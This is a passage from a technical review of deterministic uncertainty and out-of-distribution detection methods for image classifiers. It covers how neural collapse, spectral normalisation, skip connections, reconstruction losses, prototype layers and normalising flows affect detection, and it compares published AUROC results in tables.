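Postels and colleagues also tested whether the scores could predict mistakes when the input changes gradually. They applied 15 types of corruption, such as noise and blur, to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images at five levels of severity. They also tested semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, on corrupted street scenes from Cityscapes and on drives in the CARLA simulator with changing light and rain.

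Here AUROC is the probability that a wrong prediction gets a higher uncertainty than a correct one. The table includes Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off units and combines several predictions from one network.

| Method | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Cityscapes, corrupted | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
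| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | did not converge | did not converge | did not converge |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.729 | 0.744 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

SNGP beat softmax entropy on the first three datasets and matched it on CARLA, although Postels and colleagues say it is the only single-pass method that consistently beats softmax entropy. DDU was the worst or nearly the worst method on every dataset, and on CARLA its ranking was slightly worse than random.

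This is partly a consequence of DDU's design. Its density score isn't meant to measure ambiguity, which causes many mistakes. DDU uses softmax entropy for ambiguous inputs, but the test used only the density. A density score can also indicate that an image is corrupted without predicting whether the network will classify it correctly. In Mukhoti and colleagues' experiments, DDU was better than the other single-pass methods at telling corrupted CIFAR-10 images from clean ones.

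#### Changing only the strength of the constraint

If preserving distances is what improves uncertainty estimates, a stronger distance-preserving constraint should improve them more, at least until it starts to harm accuracy. Postels and colleagues varied the constraint's strength on MNIST and tested the networks on digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. They measured how well the uncertainty estimates ranked correct predictions ahead of wrong ones, relative to a perfect ranking.

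The correlation between strength and this measure was −0.83 for DUQ, −0.30 for DDU, 0.58 for SNGP and 0.76 for MIR's reconstruction term. In further tests, the strength of the Lipschitz constraints had no clear effect on OOD detection either. Postels and colleagues suspect that the constraints fail because Euclidean distance between images has little meaning.

The choice of network may also explain the result for spectral normalisation. These experiments used a plain multilayer perceptron with three hidden layers and, the description suggests, no residual connections. Without those connections, normalisation can limit stretching but can't guarantee sensitivity, whatever the coefficient. The result is therefore weak evidence against combining normalisation with residual connections. It is stronger evidence against DUQ's gradient penalty, which doesn't depend on residual connections.

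### How much each part contributes

Mukhoti and colleagues tested eight combinations of network, normalisation and score, so the effects of these three parts can be compared directly. The table shows the average change in AUROC when one part changes, taken over every setting of the other two.

| Training data, OOD data | Wide ResNet instead of VGG-16 | Density instead of entropy | Spectral normalisation |
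|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | +0.076 | +0.028 | +0.009 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | +0.059 | +0.027 | +0.003 |
| CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | +0.048 | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | +0.081 | +0.025 | +0.022 |
| CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | +0.060 | −0.019 | +0.015 |

Architecture had the largest effect on every pair. On four of them, replacing entropy with density had the second-largest effect and normalisation had the smallest. The averages don't show that normalisation helps the Wide ResNet more than the VGG-16, or that the benefit of density depends on the training set. Charpentier and colleagues' experiments suggest that residual connections are an important part of the architecture effect, but don't quantify their contribution.

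The density score may do less well on CIFAR-100 because it has too few images per class. Each class has 500 training images, while the Wide ResNet has 640 features. The features of 500 images vary in at most 499 directions around their mean, so each class's covariance matrix has no variance in at least 141 directions. Computing the density then requires a correction, such as adding a constant to each variance, and the choice of constant can determine which unfamiliar inputs get unusually low densities.

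The type of density model can matter as much as the architecture. When Charpentier and colleagues replaced a simple normalising flow in NatPN with a more flexible one, the average AUROC over five OOD sets rose from 0.510 to 0.729 for networks trained on CIFAR-100. But they trained the flow and the feature extractor jointly, so the features may have improved too.

Better pretraining also produced large gains. Charpentier and colleagues tested DUE with a ResNet-50 pretrained on either CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, then trained on CIFAR-100. Pretraining on ImageNet raised the average AUROC from 0.817 to 0.902, and the AUROC against SVHN from 0.788 to 0.922. By contrast, adding the bi-Lipschitz constraint to networks trained on CIFAR-100 brought no significant improvement.

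Recent benchmark results give little reason to expect a distance-based score or a density model to improve detection by itself. In the 2026 comparison by Hofman and colleagues, DUQ did slightly worse than a softmax network on CIFAR-10. PostNet, a predecessor of NatPN that also estimates the density of the features, was among the worst methods on ImageNet. Hofman and colleagues tested it with a ResNet-50 on photographs of plants and animals and photographs of textures. PostNet did worse than the softmax network at rejecting the predictions most likely to be wrong.

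## Neural collapse and the use of earlier layers

Each layer of a network uses only the output of the layer before it. If the last layer's features don't distinguish familiar from unfamiliar inputs, an earlier layer's features still may, and a score that uses them doesn't require retraining the network under a constraint. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2025) proposes a way to choose that earlier layer. Its measurements come from research on neural collapse, which is a different phenomenon from feature collapse despite the similar name.

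### The four properties of neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after a network already classifies its training images correctly. The loss can still fall, because the network can still raise its confidence. In three types of network and on seven image datasets, the last-layer features approached the same simple arrangement. It has four properties:

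1. The features of each class shrink to their mean μ_c, so the within-class covariance Σ_W tends to zero.
2. The class means end up equally far from the overall mean μ_G and spread as widely as possible. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two of the vectors μ_c − μ_G tends to −1/(C − 1).
3. The output weights w_c of each class line up with μ_c − μ_G.
4. The network's decision reduces to choosing the class with the nearest mean.

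With three classes, the means form an equilateral triangle, and the angle between any two of them, measured from the centre, is 120 degrees. With ten classes, the angle is about 96 degrees.

Papyan and colleagues computed these means and covariances from training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the shrinkage does not carry over to test images for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. It also describes settings where more collapse on the training set went with worse test performance.

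### Either collapse can occur without the other

Neural collapse concerns training features of the same class, whereas the feature collapse that harms uncertainty estimates occurs when unfamiliar inputs are mapped to familiar features. Suppose the training inputs have x₁ spread evenly between −2 and 2 and x₂ between −1 and 1, and the class is the sign of x₁. The input (1, 10) is then clearly unfamiliar.

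One possible feature extractor outputs the sign of x₁ and the amount by which x₂ lies outside its training range:

f(x₁, x₂) = (sign(x₁), max(0, |x₂| − 1))

Every training input gets the features (1, 0) or (−1, 0), so neural collapse is complete. But the input (1, 10) gets the features (1, 9), which are far from both. Another extractor, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, spreads the features of each class over an interval of length 2, so there is no neural collapse. Yet it gives (1, 10) the same feature as the familiar input (1, 0).

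### Two opposite readings

Jimenez and Katzfuss treat low within-class variance as a warning. They reason that if a network maps every dog to nearly the same point, it has stopped responding to differences between dogs, and may also fail to respond to differences between a dog and an unfamiliar animal.

Haas, Yolland and Rabus came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Inducing Early Neural Collapse in Deep Neural Networks for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022). In the published version of that study, Haas and colleagues suggest that neural collapse improves both sensitivity and smoothness. They took DDU, which scores inputs by the density of their features, and divided each feature vector z by its length:

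z_norm = z / ‖z‖

All features then lie on a sphere of radius 1, so the output layer has to separate the classes by direction alone. The network therefore has part of the second property of neural collapse from the start, and the other properties appeared much sooner.

Haas and colleagues trained 15 networks per setting on CIFAR-10, all with spectral normalisation. The ordinary DDU networks trained for 350 epochs. The shorter runs lasted 60 epochs for the ResNet-18 and 100 for the ResNet-50. The table gives average AUROCs.

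| Network and OOD set | Ordinary features, 350 passes | Ordinary features, short run | Unit-length features, short run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.915 | 0.912 | 0.938 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.875 | 0.824 | 0.881 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.894 | 0.841 | 0.904 |
| ResNet-50, SVHN | 0.955 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.871 | 0.837 | 0.894 |
| ResNet-50, Tiny ImageNet | 0.894 | 0.880 | 0.915 |

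Networks with unit-length features did better than networks given 350 passes of ordinary training on five of the six pairs, with 17% to 29% as much training. Their results were also more consistent. The worst of the 15 ResNet-18s scored 0.924 against SVHN, compared with 0.877 for the worst after ordinary training. Accuracy fell slightly for the ResNet-18, from 93.5% to 92.7%, and barely changed for the ResNet-50.

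The study also tested every combination of unit-length features, spectral normalisation and DDU's small architectural changes, using ResNet-18s and SVHN. Unit-length features raised the average AUROC by 0.011 to 0.055 across all four comparisons. Spectral normalisation raised it by 0.013 and 0.023 with ordinary features, but gave no measurable improvement with unit-length features, where the changes were +0.002 and −0.006.

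### Does neural collapse cause the improvement?

Normalisation improved detection and strengthened neural collapse, but this doesn't show that one caused the other. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) offer a different explanation for why unit length helps. They found that feature vectors vary strongly in length in many networks, which violates the assumption that each class's features form a Gaussian cloud. Normalising the features makes the Gaussians fit better. On this account, the score could improve even if normalisation didn't change what information the network kept.

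Haas and colleagues ran an experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of neural collapse. They took 15 ResNet-18s with ordinary features after 50 passes of training and continued training two copies of each. One copy kept the usual cross-entropy loss. For the other, they replaced the loss with a sum of measures of neural collapse, to push the network directly towards the arrangement that Papyan and colleagues described. After two more passes, the average AUROC had risen by 0.038 in the networks trained for neural collapse and by 0.008 in the others. The networks with the usual loss gained no more than 0.017 on average, even after up to 20 passes.

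This is the best evidence that the arrangement of training features affects OOD detection. However, the two groups also differed in batch size (2,048 images for the networks trained for neural collapse, 1,024 for other runs). The new loss pushed the class means to equal lengths, so Müller and Hein's explanation may account for part of the gain. The gain also didn't last, as nearly all the networks got worse after about five passes of direct training for neural collapse.

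The pattern in ordinary training was similar. Over all 350 passes, the AUROC rose as the angles between class means approached their ideal values (its correlation with the remaining deviation was −0.894). Between passes 150 and 350, the two were uncorrelated. A network in the middle of training is still learning to classify, and better features could improve both the AUROC and the angles. Haas and colleagues conclude that more neural collapse is not always better and that the mechanism is unclear.

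The study's normalised networks had far more neural collapse than the unnormalised ones. With spectral normalisation and DDU's other changes, the study's measure of within-class variance fell from 2.69 to 0.17 after 60 passes. The study is easy to misread on this point, and Yang and colleagues cite it in 2026 as evidence that features close to neural collapse harm the separation of OOD inputs and that normalisation partly repairs this.

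### How both findings can hold

The two sets of results are compatible, because neither within-class variance nor the angles between class means determine where OOD inputs land in feature space. Suppose a typical familiar test image has features at distance 1 from its class mean, and an OOD image has features at distance 3. If further training shrinks the familiar distance to 0.5 and leaves the OOD image at 3, the OOD image is six times as far out instead of three, and is easier to detect. If the same training also pulls the OOD image in to 0.3, it looks more typical than the familiar one. Within-class variance falls equally in both cases. This fits the condition for a perfect nearest-neighbour score, which lets training inputs share features as long as OOD inputs stay away from those features.

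Jimenez and Katzfuss are more accurate about sensitivity, though. If two different photographs of dogs map to the same point, K_L is zero, however well the network detects unfamiliar animals. Neural collapse therefore cannot improve sensitivity in the bi-Lipschitz sense. It may still improve detection by leaving more empty space between the classes for unfamiliar features to fall into.

Normalisation can cause feature collapse. The feature vectors (1, 0) and (10, 0) both become (1, 0), so an OOD input whose features point in the same direction as a familiar class becomes indistinguishable from it. Normalisation therefore removes useful information if OOD feature vectors tend to be short, as *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) reports. In a network with only two features, trained on CIFAR-10, the features of SVHN images gathered near the origin.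 This crowding is useful if familiar features stay away from the origin, because a short feature vector then indicates an unfamiliar input.

A year later, the same researchers built a score on this idea in *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization* (Haas, Yolland and Rabus, 2023). They normalise the features during training but use their length before normalisation as the score, treating images with short features as unfamiliar. They argue that ordinary training pushes all features towards the same length, as neural collapse predicts, so the length loses information about individual images. With normalisation, the output layer receives only the direction of the features, so their lengths are free to vary.

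They also explain why familiar inputs should get longer features. Once the loss depends only on the feature vector's direction, its gradient is at right angles to the vector, so each gradient step makes the vector longer. A vector of length 10 grows to √101, or about 10.05, after one such step of length 1, and to about 14.1 after a hundred. More of the weight updates affect images with common patterns, so their features should grow more. Haas and colleagues add that the strength of this effect depends on the model and the data.

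With a ResNet-18 and 60 passes, the length score reached an AUROC of 0.974 against SVHN and 0.887 against CIFAR-100. The feature density in their 2022 study reached 0.938 and 0.881. Other differences between the two studies may have contributed, but the result suggests that DDU with unit-length features discards useful information. The 2023 paper also calls the earlier study's connection to neural collapse "not clear" and states that the length score doesn't need neural collapse to work.

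### Probabilistic skip connections

A probabilistic skip connection connects an intermediate layer of a trained network to a new output layer, bypassing the layers in between. The network's own weights don't change. Jimenez and Katzfuss's procedure has five steps.

**Measure the within-class variance at every layer.** For each layer, they compute

r = Tr(Σ_W) / Tr(Σ_T)

where the total covariance Σ_T describes how the training features vary around their overall mean. The trace Tr adds up the variances of all the coordinates. A ratio of 0 means that every class has shrunk to a point, and a ratio of 1 means that the class means coincide. Jimenez and Katzfuss count a layer as collapsed if r is below 0.2, which happens when the variance within classes is less than a quarter of the variance between them.

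One can measure how well each layer separates the classes by assigning each validation image to the class with the nearest mean at that layer and recording the accuracy.

They choose the layer with the highest nearest-mean accuracy among those with a ratio r above 0.2. If r is very close to the cutoff, they combine the layers just before and just after it.

Jimenez and Katzfuss reduce the number of features because intermediate layers are large. In a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10, the chosen layer has 131,072 outputs per image, so a full covariance matrix would have about 17 billion entries. They ignore covariances between different channels, then apply a Tucker decomposition, which resembles principal component analysis but reduces the channels and the positions in the image separately, keeping the main patterns of variation in each.

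**Fitting the new output layer.** As in DDU, they fit one Gaussian per class to the reduced features. They also train a linear classifier on these features and approximate the uncertainty in its weights with a Gaussian.

The rule favours accurate layers because distances measured in layers close to the raw pixels reflect little of an image's content. The deep Vecchia ensemble, an earlier method by Jimenez and Katzfuss, avoids choosing a layer by combining models fitted to all the intermediate layers, but it works only for regression.

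### What the experiments found

Jimenez and Katzfuss trained one ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with spectral normalisation and one without, and plotted both statistics for every layer. With normalisation, r fell below 0.2 only at the final layer, which comes after the feature extractor. Without it, r fell below 0.2 earlier, but several of the layers before that point classified images almost as accurately as the last layer. Normalisation also lowered nearest-mean accuracy in all but the last two layers. They interpret this to mean that spectral normalisation makes the network use more of its depth to separate the classes.

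In a smaller test, they returned to van Amersfoort and colleagues' problem in which the label depends only on the sign of x₁. They moved a training input along x₂ and followed its features through a small residual network. With a low normalisation coefficient, the original and moved inputs still had different features in the last layer. With a high coefficient, their features merged in the last layer but remained different in an earlier layer. This supports the idea that a late layer can discard information that an earlier layer retains, though they tested only one small network at each of the two coefficients.

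The main test used DDU's mixture of clean and ambiguous digits, with pictures of clothing as OOD inputs. The table shows how well feature density separated clothing from digits and how well the entropy of the predictions separated ambiguous digits from clean ones.

| Network | AUROC, clothing | AUROC, ambiguous digits |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 0.99 | 0.84 |
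| ResNet-18 with skip connection | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| VGG-16 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| VGG-16 with skip connection | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The VGG-16 result is promising because spectral normalisation can't guarantee sensitivity in a network without residual connections. The last layer's features depend only on the earlier layer's, so the earlier layer must contain whatever information the new score used. But the skip connection also changes how the features are reduced and scaled before the Gaussians are fitted. Jimenez and Katzfuss did not process the last layer of the VGG-16 in the same way, so some of the gain may come from a better Gaussian fit.

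Jimenez and Katzfuss conclude that the intermediate layer is a good substitute for spectral normalisation, but on ResNet-18 neither remedy improved the AUROC at two decimal places, although they see a modest improvement in the density plots. Both remedies also made entropy worse at detecting ambiguous digits.

An AUROC of 0.99 leaves little room for feature collapse. If the features of a share p of the OOD inputs fully overlapped with those of familiar inputs, the AUROC could be at most 1 − p/2, so p is at most about 2%, or 3% allowing for rounding. Mukhoti and colleagues point out in their appendix that if the densities of familiar and OOD inputs don't overlap at all, no OOD input can have the features of a familiar one, and they use this to argue that a normalised ResNet-18 avoided feature collapse. The later result suggests that the network would have mostly avoided it without normalisation,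 at least for clothing.

This result doesn't show that residual networks never need a remedy. The baseline scores 0.99, so the task is too easy to rank the remedies. The paper also reports OOD detection on only this pair of datasets and doesn't report the variation between training runs.

On CIFAR-10, Jimenez and Katzfuss measured only the quality of predictions on familiar images. Over ten runs with a Wide ResNet, the skip connection reduced the calibration error from 0.023 to 0.005, while accuracy fell from 96.0% to 95.8%. With spectral normalisation, the calibration error was 0.022. The new classifier, which averages over uncertain weights, could explain the skip connection's lower calibration error even if sensitivity did not change.

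### Do the two statistics measure sensitivity and smoothness?

Jimenez and Katzfuss use r and nearest-mean accuracy as proxies for sensitivity and smoothness, respectively. Both are measured on in-distribution data only, and the toy problem with x₁ and x₂ shows how they can mislead. The last column gives the distance from the features of the unfamiliar input (1, 10) to the nearest training features, assuming a dense training set.

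| Features | r | Nearest-mean accuracy | Distance of (1, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs unchanged | 0.40 | 100% | 9 |
| Sign of x₁, and how far x₂ lies outside its training range | 0 | 100% | 9 |
| x₁ only | 0.25 | 100% | 0 |

With a cutoff of 0.2, the rule rejects the features that distinguish the unfamiliar input from familiar ones and accepts the features that don't. Real layers may not behave this way, but we can't determine from the statistics whether they do.

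The ratio r also depends on how far apart the classes are. Moving the class means ten times further apart lowers r even if the differences within each class stay the same. DDU's Gaussians adapt to the spread of each class, so a small within-class variance is a problem only when noise hides the remaining variation.

In the paper's measurements, r rose after the Tucker projection from 0.28 to 0.50 for the ResNet-50 and from 0.26 to 0.36 for the VGG-16. A projection cannot restore a difference that the layer has already removed, so the higher ratio can't mean that the network has become more sensitive to its input.

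Nearest-mean accuracy is also a poor measure of smoothness. Multiplying all the features by 1,000 multiplies K_U by 1,000 but leaves the accuracy unchanged. Using the sign of x₁ as the feature gives perfect accuracy, but K_U is not finite because the sign jumps at zero. The two statistics are still reasonable for finding layers that separate the classes and retain some variety within them. Only a test on unfamiliar inputs can show whether such a layer also separates those inputs.

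### Later layers sometimes detect better

In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) compared the layers of a VGG-17 trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers with stronger neural collapse were better at OOD detection (a correlation of 0.77) and worse when their features were reused to classify new kinds of images (−0.60). The detection result is evidence against the claim that neural collapse generally destroys the information needed for OOD detection, because less collapsed layers should then detect better.

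They therefore use separate layers for detecting OOD images and for classifying new kinds of images. The main part of their network trains with a term that keeps features spread out. Two further layers, whose fixed weights are arranged like the class means in neural collapse, then compress the features. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the VGG-17 wrongly accepted an average of 65% of OOD images across eight datasets with the compressed features, and 88% with the spread-out ones. In classifying new kinds of images, the error was 42% with the spread-out features and 66% with the compressed ones.

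This doesn't refute the case for skip connections, because Harun and colleagues scored images by their energy, log Σ_k exp(logit_k). This score measures how strongly the output layer responds to an image, and it works better when the classes are well separated. A density fitted to the features can also use information unrelated to the classes, and earlier layers hold more of it.

Some of their other results also weaken the evidence for a link between neural collapse and detection. With one fixed layer instead of two, within-class variance was slightly lower (0.375 against 0.393), but the share of OOD images accepted rose from 65% to 87%. In a small vision transformer, their method increased within-class variance from 2.47 to 2.75 compared with ordinary training, but the share of OOD images accepted fell from 90% to 83%.

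The best layer probably depends on how the unfamiliar images differ from the familiar ones. Haas and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Yu and colleagues that scores images by the length of an intermediate layer's output. It chooses the layer using training images whose pixels have been shuffled, in place of real OOD data. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the method had an AUROC of 0.978 against SVHN but only 0.745 against CIFAR-100, whose images are more similar to CIFAR-10's. A detector that relies on visual style can succeed on SVHN but fail on CIFAR-100. Digits and clothing also differ greatly in shape and texture, so the VGG-16's perfect score is little evidence of how a skip connection would do on similar-looking photographs.

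Other methods try to control or exploit where OOD features lie. Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2024), in *NECO*, hypothesized that neural collapse affects OOD features too. They observed that these features become increasingly perpendicular to those of the training classes as training continues, and built a score on that geometry. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Pursuing Feature Separation Based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, fine-tune the network with a collection of OOD images to enforce the separation rather than relying on ordinary training to produce it. This addresses the relevant distance directly, but it requires OOD examples that resemble those the network will later receive.

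A layer that suits one trained network may not suit another. Pan and Cao (2026), in *Towards Understanding Neural Collapse*, found that batch normalisation, suitable weight decay and a lower training loss all strengthen neural collapse. Changing any of these could move the point at which r drops below 0.2, even if the architecture and training data stay the same, so each change to the training procedure requires choosing the layer again.

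## Which input differences the features should keep

Constraints on training and scores from earlier layers are both meant to preserve more of the differences between inputs. In the bi-Lipschitz inequality, the choice of input distance d determines which differences are worth preserving. For images, spectral normalisation and related methods use the Euclidean distance between pixel values.

### Why pixel distance is a poor guide

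Suppose a greyscale image of 32 × 32 pixels has vertical stripes, each two pixels wide and alternately black (0) and white (1). Shifting the pattern sideways by two pixels changes all 1,024 pixels by 1, so the Euclidean distance between the old and new images is √1,024 = 32. Replacing an object of 5 × 5 pixels with a completely different one, while the stripes stay in place, changes at most 25 pixels by at most 1 each, so the distance is at most √25 = 5.

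Stripes are an extreme case, but gentle shading gives a similar result. If the brightness rises and falls smoothly between 0 and 1 every 16 pixels, an image shifted by two pixels is still a Euclidean distance of about 8.7 from the original.

A bi-Lipschitz network moves the features by at least 32 · K_L for the shifted stripes and by at most 5 · K_U for the new object. If it preserves pixel distances faithfully enough that its distortion K_U/K_L is below 6.4, it therefore always makes the error of moving the features further for the shift than for the object.

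The condition for a perfect nearest-neighbour score also fails. Suppose the original image is the only training image, the shifted image should count as familiar, and the image with the new object should count as OOD. Then R/r is 5/32, or about 0.16. A network's distortion is always at least 1, so no network can meet the condition with this distance.

### The conflict between invariance and detection

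A classifier generalises better if it ignores the shift, but a detector has to respond to the new object. Neither change affects any label in the training set, so training on the labels alone can't make the network drop one and keep the other. That distinction has to come from another source, such as the architecture, a second training task or more varied data.

There are three replies to the objection, each an attempt to supply what is missing. One is to build known invariances into the distance or the network. For example, we can define the distance between two images as the smallest pixel distance over all shifts of one of them. The shifted stripes are then at distance 0, while the new object can still be up to 5 away. In practice, people build in invariances by making the network average over positions or by training it on randomly altered copies of the images.

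This works only for changes that someone can specify in advance, and it hides those changes even where they matter. In *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020) tried to detect mirror images of the test set from the density of a network's features. The AUROC was about 0.50 at every layer on both CIFAR-10 and the house numbers of SVHN, and an ensemble scored about the same. Random mirroring during training would explain this. Such mirroring is harmless for photographs of animals, but the network should not treat a mirrored house number as ordinary.

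Another reply is to measure distance only along paths through natural images. If pixels still determine the length of each step, the shifted stripes remain at least 32 away, because a path is never shorter than the straight line between its ends. The new object may end up much further away, since there may be no gradual series of natural images from one object to the other. That would raise R/r, but the distance is undefined for inputs that aren't natural images, which a detector should also catch.

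The remaining answer is that features need to preserve only information about the input, not distances. An invertible network does this by design. But preserving information does not make it usable for a density score, as the layer-by-layer results of Postels and colleagues show. No layer can contain more information about the input than the layer before it, so if preserving information were enough, early layers should be the safest choice. The table gives AUROCs for a ResNet-18.

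| Training data, OOD data | Layer 1 | Layer 19 | Layer 34 | Ensemble of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.991 | 0.934 | 0.907 | 0.976 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.042 | 0.091 | 0.736 | 0.723 |
| CIFAR-10, white noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.681 | 0.999 |
| SVHN, SVHN rotated by 90° | 0.615 | 0.689 | 0.918 | 0.957 |

With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the density estimate at layer 1 scored nearly every house number as more familiar than the CIFAR-10 test images. Density models fitted directly to images make the same mistake. Estimates from the early layers detected white noise perfectly but mostly missed rotated digits, probably because these layers represent small local patterns, which rotation changes little. Layer 1 still contained the information needed to detect the house numbers, since later layers, which depend only on layer 1, did better, but the density there depended mostly on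 other properties of the images.

### Reconstruction terms

A reconstruction term rewards the network for keeping information. In the method that later became known as MIR, Postels and colleagues add a decoder D, which tries to recover the input x from the features z of a chosen layer, and train with

loss = classification loss + λ · (mean squared error between x and D(z))

In their 2022 comparison, Postels and colleagues describe such methods as independent of the choice of a distance. That is true of invertible networks, but a squared error depends on pixel distance. If two inputs x and y have the same features, the decoder gives the same output for both. Its best output is the image halfway between them, which leaves a squared error of ‖x − y‖²/4 for each. This error is 256 when the features merge the shifted stripes with the original, and 6.25 when they merge the old object with the new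 one. The term therefore penalizes ignoring the shift about 41 times as strongly as ignoring the change of object.

The early results were still encouraging. In 2020, Postels and colleagues tested the term on a small network trained on digits, with images of clothing as OOD data, and on a ResNet-18 trained on SVHN, with STL-10 photographs as OOD data. In both cases the AUROC rose with the term's weight λ, and the gain appeared at weights too small to reduce accuracy noticeably. However, densities from earlier layers gave a similar improvement with no change to training. With ordinary training on the digits, the AUROC was 0.811 at layer 10, where they added the decoder, and 0.975 at layer 1.

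The ResNet-18's decoder took its input from layer 19 because the last layer examined has only ten numbers. Later layers could therefore still discard what the reconstruction term preserved. In later tests by Charpentier and colleagues, features collapsed despite such a term. Franchi and colleagues add that high-resolution images are hard to reconstruct, and that a network may focus on useless detail at the expense of the overall scene.

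### Prototype layers

Franchi and colleagues wanted a method that doesn't depend on input distances at all. Their Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty (LDU) compares the features with m learned reference vectors, or prototypes, p₁ to p_m. The comparison uses the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

S_i = (z · p_i) / (‖z‖ ‖p_i‖)

The output layer receives the numbers exp(−S_i) instead of z. Two added losses push the prototypes apart and discourage the network from relying on just one of them. A small second network takes the same numbers as input and learns to predict the classification loss, and its prediction is used as the uncertainty score.

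A score trained on the network's own errors reflects mistakes on familiar data. On the two crescents, LDU was at first uncertain only between the classes. It became uncertain around the data as a whole only after Franchi and colleagues trained the second network on artificial outliers. They considered this step unnecessary for their image experiments.

Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation (DDAR) keeps the prototypes but replaces the error predictor with DUQ's kernel and centroids, without DUQ's gradient penalty. Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024) report in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* that DDAR overcomes feature collapse. The table shows AUROCs for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from the two studies.

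| Method | LDU study | DDAR study |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax network | 0.803 | 0.928 |
| Ensemble | 0.851 | 0.947 |
| DUQ | 0.845 | 0.939 |
| SNGP | 0.845 | 0.940 |
| DDU | 0.820 | 0.936 |
| MIR | 0.757 | 0.912 |
| LDU | 0.872 | 0.945 |
| DDAR | not tested | 0.949 |

Each new method came first in its own study, but the margins in the DDAR study were small. DDAR led LDU by 0.004, about the standard deviation between runs. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, DDAR scored 0.829 and an ensemble scored 0.832. On requests that matched none of a chatbot's 150 services, DDAR and SNGP both scored 0.969.

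The LDU figure in the table is for 128 prototypes. Franchi and colleagues say that detection improves with more prototypes, but 32 prototypes (0.813) did worse than 16 (0.848). Each setting had only three training runs, so much of the variation between settings may be due to chance.

Nor does either method rule out collapse. Both scores still depend on x only through f(x), and the cosine also ignores the length of the feature vector. Franchi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee that their features separate familiar from OOD data. Zhang and colleagues do claim a guarantee. Their proposition calls the prototype layer "distance preserving", but it proves only

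‖exp(−S(z₁)) − exp(−S(z₂))‖ ≤ τ · ‖z₁ − z₂‖

This is only an upper bound, so it doesn't guarantee sensitivity, and it starts from the features z rather than from the input.

The term in DDAR's printed loss that is meant to keep prototypes apart would pull them together when minimised. It is minus the sum of their cosine similarities, so two identical prototypes give −1 and two opposite ones give +1. This may be a misprint, but it would affect anyone who implements the method from the formula.

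### Normalising flows on the features

A normalising flow can replace the Gaussians that DDU fits to the features. It learns an invertible function g that turns the features into a simple distribution p₀, such as a standard normal, and computes the density by

log p(z) = log p₀(g(z)) + log |det J(z)|

where J is the Jacobian of g. The determinant corrects for how much g stretches or squeezes the space around z. A flow can therefore fit curved or uneven clouds of features that a Gaussian would describe badly.

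Dirmeier, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty quantification and out-of-distribution detection using surjective normalizing flows*, keep the residual connections and spectral normalisation of DDU but model the density of the features with a normalizing flow. This loosens the assumption about the shape of the feature distribution but doesn't address how sensitive the features are to input differences. Some of the flow's layers reduce dimension by splitting the features into two groups, modelling the first group's density given the second, and passing on only the second. The dropped features still count towards the total density.

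An experiment tested the flow on simulated movements of 800 people, each making 2,000 visits to places such as shops and offices. A transformer predicted the next visit, and changing how readily the simulated people explored new places produced the out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets. A statistical test checked whether the average density of 100 or 200 examples differed from that of the training data. For one OOD dataset, with 100 examples, the average p-value was 0.47 for a mixture of Gaussians, 4 × 10⁻¹¹ for an ordinary flow and 9 × 10⁻²⁵ for the flow with dimension-reducing layers.

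The flows also produced false positives. With 200 held-out familiar examples, the average p-values were 0.008 and 0.012, so a test at the usual 5% level would typically reject familiar data as OOD. The likely cause is overfitting, since both flows gave their training data noticeably higher density than the held-out data. Comparing new data with a held-out familiar set instead of the training set would avoid this. The test compares whole datasets, so it doesn't show that the flow can detect a single OOD input.

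Training the flow together with the network, as PostNet does, could change which differences the features keep. But according to the 2022 study by Postels and colleagues, PostNet needs a feature space of at most ten dimensions, which raises the risk of collapse. PostNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 52%, compared with 61% for a softmax network.

### Large pre-trained networks

Self-supervised training uses no labels, so no set of classes determines what the network may discard. One version trains the network to fill in hidden parts of an image. In contrastive learning, another common version, the network learns to recognise two altered copies of an image as the same and to tell them apart from copies of other images. What it may discard then depends on the alterations. If the copies differ in colour and cropping, training discourages the features from recording these, but it rewards recording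 almost anything else that distinguishes one photograph from another. DCU, which did best on SVHN in the comparison on a shared backbone, trains its features this way.

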